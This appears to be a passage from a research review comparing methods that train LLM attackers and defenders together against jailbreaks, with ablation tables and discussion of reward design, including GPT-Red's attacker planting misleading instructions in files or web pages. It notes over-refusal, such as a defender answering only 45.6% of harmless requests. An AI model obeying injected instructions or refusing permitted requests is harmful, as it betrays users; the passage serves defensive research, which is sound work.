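AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways, and further experiments on Qwen test some of these differences separately. The figures are again the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame with comparisons | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
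| the same, attacker does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| the same, judge scores each text alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| the same, no running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It differs mainly in using non-zero-sum rewards and two separate models, so its advantage could come from either. On HarmBench, the GRPO version improves on Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 points, compared with 12.1 for the full method. On Llama, fewer than 2% of attacks succeed against it on each of the three tests, but it answers only 45.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 72.8% for Self-RedTeam.

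Removing the running average worsens AdvGame's results far more than stopping the attacker from improving. Much of AdvGame's success therefore comes from how it trains the models, and less of it comes from having an opponent that adapts. Paulus and colleagues report no experiment that changes only the attacker's reward, which would be needed to test the non-zero-sum design directly.

Their argument about gibberish also applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, which rewards the defender based on whether its reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. A nonsensical reply to a harmless request would probably count as neither, so the defender would get its full reward and the attacker would gain nothing. Whether zero-sum rewards encourage gibberish therefore depends on how the judge classifies it.

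### Other systems in 2026

*ACEA* (2026), which proposes an arena for testing attackers against defenders, lists five methods that train the two together. Some use one model for both roles, while others, including *MAGIC* (2026), use separate models to avoid conflicts during training.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use separate models and update them in turn. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's score for success. The attacker earns an additional reward for coherent prompts that stay faithful to the request, and the defender earns one for helpful answers to harmless requests that the attacker does not rewrite. If each attack consists of one prompt and the rewards are simply added, each extra reward depends on only one player's action. The game then has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game, despite the different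 rewards. (In practice, Bullwinkel and colleagues rescale the rewards separately before combining them.)

They also found that GRPO can train both models, although Paulus and colleagues had found it unstable. Their method trains the attacker alone first, so that the defender does not dominate from the start. But the attacks became less varied during training, which may leave the defender unprepared for unfamiliar ones.

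OpenAI has trained attackers and defenders with different rewards on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker trained against a varied group of defenders that learn at the same time. They used it to help train GPT-5.6. The defenders work on tasks that involve outside material, such as files or web pages, in which the attacker can place misleading instructions. The attacker is rewarded for causing a specified failure, while a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. A defender that protects itself by abandoning the task therefore loses reward without the attacker gaining any. Wallace and colleagues report stable training, with attackers finding new strategies as the defenders improved. Training with different rewards can therefore work at that scale, but finding out whether the difference makes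 the defenders more robust would require a comparison with zero-sum rewards.
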